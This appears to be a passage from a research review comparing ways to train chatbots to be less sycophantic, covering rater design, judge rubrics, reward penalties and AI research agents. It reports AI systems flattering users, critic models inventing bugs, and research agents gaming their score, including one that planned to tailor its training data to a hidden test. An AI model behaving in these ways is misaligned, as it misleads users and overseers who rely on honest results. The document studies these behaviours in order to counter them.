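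Hindsight training made the chatbot more honest about televisions but had little effect on its sycophancy. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

Developers could also follow up with real users. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer an optional mode trained on longer-term results, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. They acknowledge that these results are scarce, arrive late and are hard to trace to particular replies. A user who reports fewer regrets after forty conversations in a month would struggle to say which one helped. Their proposal would also let users choose an assistant that challenges them, so they would have asked for any criticism they received.

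### Choosing and helping the raters

A later rating doesn't help if the rater still can't see the mistake. An expert might see it at once, and there is some evidence that hiring experts would change what a reward model learns. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of answers. Among the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

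Jha didn't measure sycophancy or train a reward model, so the study can't show that experts are harder to flatter. The two experts gave different verdicts on about half of all pairs, which suggests that one expert per pair is not enough. AI judges would be cheaper, but the three that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters, which fits their finding that Community Alignment's international annotators showed almost no overall preference for unwarranted agreement. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people are most biased when rating answers to their own prompts, having someone else rate those answers would also help. Neither group trained models to test these changes.

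A developer can instead help ordinary raters notice more flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that people found more flaws in answers when a model suggested criticisms. Checking a suggested flaw is easier than finding one, so a rater who would have missed a circular step in a proof might recognise it once a model points to it.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had naturally occurring errors. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a rater. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The researchers trained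 the critics with RLHF too, so a critic could score well by reporting a bug that only sounded plausible.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI rater 87.7%. The AI rater judged each sentence several times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the same verdict. For the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, people's majority verdicts were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI rater decide the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

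Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters judging those sentences also saw search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep checking whether its assistance still helped raters.

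These studies measured whether raters noticed errors, not whether a chatbot trained on their ratings became less sycophantic. Giving raters better information will also do little when they see the mistake and still prefer the kinder reply.

### Writing the judge's instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how the wording of an AI judge's instructions affects the model trained on its ratings. For each of 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and courtesy, they used one rubric that emphasised the value and another that favoured its opposite. The rubrics that emphasised a value never mentioned sycophancy, but some came close to requiring it. The one for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

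The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight replies, the judge scored them from 1 to 5, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test replies on average, compared with 36.93% for the opposite rubrics. This difference of 2.95 percentage points had grown steadily from 0.34 at step 10. The emphasised rubrics led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

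Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values they expected to show this effect. They had a language model estimate how likely each of 3,602 values was to encourage sycophancy. They then tested 200 of the riskier and more common ones on 20 pairs of replies, asking which reply a judge who prized that value would prefer. The final 20 came from the values that most often favoured the sycophantic reply.

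This is a sensible way to test whether a rubric can make a model more sycophantic at all, because with values picked at random, rubrics that encourage agreement and rubrics that discourage it could cancel out. But it makes 2.95 points a poor estimate of a typical rubric's effect. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random values, emphasising some values raised inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as "realistic expectations" and "clinical precision", lowered it.

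The experiment gives less support for using rubrics to reduce inappropriate agreement. Training with a neutral judge led to inappropriate agreement in 37.89% of replies, and the rubrics that rewarded correction lowered that rate by only about one percentage point. The test also couldn't show whether models trained with those rubrics had become too critical. None of its messages contained a claim labelled valid, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored perfectly.

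The courtesy rubric rewarded replies that never contradict the user. A developer might do better with a rubric that separates tone from content and rewards replies that contradict the user courteously, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Subtracting the reward for agreement

If a reward model already favours agreement, the developer can subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree more often with false beliefs.

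Training at optimisation pressure β multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(βr), so subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies its weight by a further e^(−βλ). If a share p of answers agreed before training, the share afterwards is

p' = p·m₁·e^(−βλ) / (p·m₁·e^(−βλ) + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here m₁ is again the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers before the penalty, and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. The share stays at p if m₁·e^(−βλ) equals m₀, which gives

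λ = ln(m₁ / m₀) / β

When m₁ is no larger than m₀, training wouldn't increase agreement anyway, so the penalty is zero.

Suppose the model starts with p = 0.30 and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. Then m₁ / m₀ is e^(0.5β), and the formula gives λ = 0.5. Without a penalty, agreement would rise to 0.41 at β = 1 and 0.76 at β = 4. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for agreeing answers makes the two kinds of answer equally rewarding, so agreement stays at 0.30 for both values of β.

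When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the training pressure, β. In the earlier example with one exceptionally charming answer in ten, the formula gives a penalty of zero at β = 0.5 but about 0.93 at β = 4. A developer who set the penalty during a trial run at low pressure would need to recalculate it before training at higher pressure.

The penalty doesn't change how agreeing answers rank against each other, or how corrections do, so training can still favour clearer answers within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other way of preventing the increase in endorsing false beliefs stays closer to the result of ordinary training. But preventing the increase still leaves the model endorsing 30% of false beliefs. Lowering that to 10% at β = 1 would take a penalty of about 1.85.

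Applying the penalty to true beliefs would discourage correct agreement. Suppose a student's proof is sound and the model says so in 90% of its answers. With the same reward gap of 0.5 and β = 4, ordinary training would raise that share to about 98.5%. The penalty would hold it at 90%, so the model would still tell one student in ten that a sound proof was wrong. If raters had no preference between confirming and disputing the proof, the penalty would lower the share to 55%.

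Shapira and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only when the user's belief is false. The developer must know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for questions with established answers. The developer must also detect agreement, which is harder because an answer can support the user just by selecting favourable arguments. Training against an imperfect detector would favour whatever agreement the detector missed. Chatbot Arena's controls for style and sentiment have a similar limit.

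The evidence for the penalty is mostly mathematical, because Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with it. They cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and then picked the highest-scoring of several answers. This made the chosen answers less sycophantic.

### Giving more weight to users' mistakes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, then giving more weight to cases where the user needed correction.

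Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. In 800 pairs the user is right, and raters choose agreement 90% of the time. In the other 200 the user is wrong, and raters choose agreement 40% of the time. A reward model that always predicts agreement matches the raters' choice in 80% of pairs. Learning to recognise when the user is wrong would raise that only to 84%, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn the difference.

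If the developer counts each pair with a mistaken user 16 times, a reward model that always predicts agreement is right only half the time, while one that recognises the user's mistakes is right 66% of the time. Telling true beliefs from false ones therefore improves the model's accuracy much more than it would without the extra weight. A model that can't tell them apart will stop favouring agreement altogether, even with users who are right.

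Reweighting also can't repair ratings that favour agreement with mistaken users. If raters chose agreement in 58% of those pairs, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures imply for HH-RLHF, counting the pairs 16 times would strengthen the bias. Any pair sorted into the wrong group would also count 16 times, which is a concern because AI graders often disagreed about which answers were inappropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on reweighted data, so how well reweighting works is still unknown.

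### Replacing satisfaction ratings

When a program can check an answer, developers can train a model without using people's approval as the reward. An assistant could be rewarded for finding the circular step in a student's proof, whether or not the student wanted to hear about it. But programs can't check tone or most personal advice, and the model may neglect whatever the checks leave out. This kind of training also doesn't ensure that a model stops echoing users in other conversations. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 repeated users' opinions more often after it.

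Written principles apply more widely, because an AI judge can use them to assess any conversation. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which needn't inherit the biases of human raters. Yet the rubric experiment shows that written criteria can also reward agreement. The judge may also have learned human preferences during its own training. Jha suggests this may be why AI judges sided with crowdworkers, but had no information about the judges' training to test the idea. Relying on principles also shifts some of the say over what counts as a good answer from users to the people who write the principles.

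Users' follow-up messages are another possible substitute for ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses them. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the model re-evaluates its earlier answer with the complaint in view, and training then discourages the words that the complaint made less likely. The complaint is more informative than a thumbs-down because it shows what went wrong. But a student may also wrongly insist that a circular proof is sound after the model has objected to it. If that reply makes the objection less likely, the method could teach the model to give in sooner.

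Developers could also leave users' ratings out of training and keep the other rewards. A model would then have less opportunity to learn which users to flatter, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. Training would lose a source of information about failures that only users notice, such as a reply that answered the wrong question, but developers could still read the ratings to find these failures and fix them in other ways. Annotators or AI judges would presumably still score the answers, so the model could learn to please them.

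### Automated research on sycophancy

A developer can also train a model specifically to be less sycophantic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to do this. Teams of five agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including sycophancy. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and saw its test scores, then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

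The rules forbade training on test questions or on answers from a stronger model. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One recipe in the agents' shared notes pairs a plain question with a version in which the user applies pressure, and trains the model to answer the pressured version as it would the plain one. This helps only if the model's answer to the plain question is right.

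The agents were scored on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result their method closed, averaged across tests so that the score was zero if any one test failed to improve. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap. For example, if all the tests improved equally, a model that had avoided sycophancy in 40% of cases would reach roughly 54% or 58%. The leading method also beat the original model on a sycophancy test that the agents never saw.

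An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

The improvements came with lower scores for following instructions on all ten problems, and the researchers' check could miss losses of up to about 11 points. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Later training the same model on thumbs-up ratings might bring the sycophancy back.

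The agents were also working for a score, and some cheated. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In one case, an agent planned to model its training examples on the sycophancy test and vary the wording enough to defend them as generic.

In a separate trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The approach can therefore work on a large model, at least for problems that someone already knows how to measure.

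### How the designs compare

| Design | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Remaining way to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratings | Rating before the outcome is known | Moderate: people tested the chatbots, but an AI supplied the training ratings | Causing harm that the user never discovers |
| Expert or broader groups of raters | Missed errors and shared biases | Indirect: different raters choose differently | Appealing to the new raters' own tastes |
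| AI critiques and evidence for raters | Missed errors | Good for accuracy, untested for sycophancy | Kindness that raters prefer even when they see the error |
| Rubrics that reward correction | Instructions that favour agreement | Controlled experiment on one small model, with a small effect | Criticism that impresses the AI judge |
| Agreement penalty | Higher rewards for endorsing false beliefs | Mathematical proof, plus a related experiment | Agreement that the detector misses |
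| Reweighting by validity | Too few examples of mistaken users | Untested | Any bias in how raters judge mistaken users |
| Checkable rewards | Dependence on approval | Mixed: sycophancy can still rise on matters of opinion | Anything the checks leave out |
| Written principles | Biases of human raters | Limited: depends heavily on the wording | Satisfying the judge's reading of the principles |
| No user ratings in training | Flattery aimed at particular users | Indirect | Pleasing annotators or AI judges |
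| Training against sycophancy | Sycophancy the model already has | Good on tests of small models, early for large ones | Kinds of flattery that the tests don't cover |
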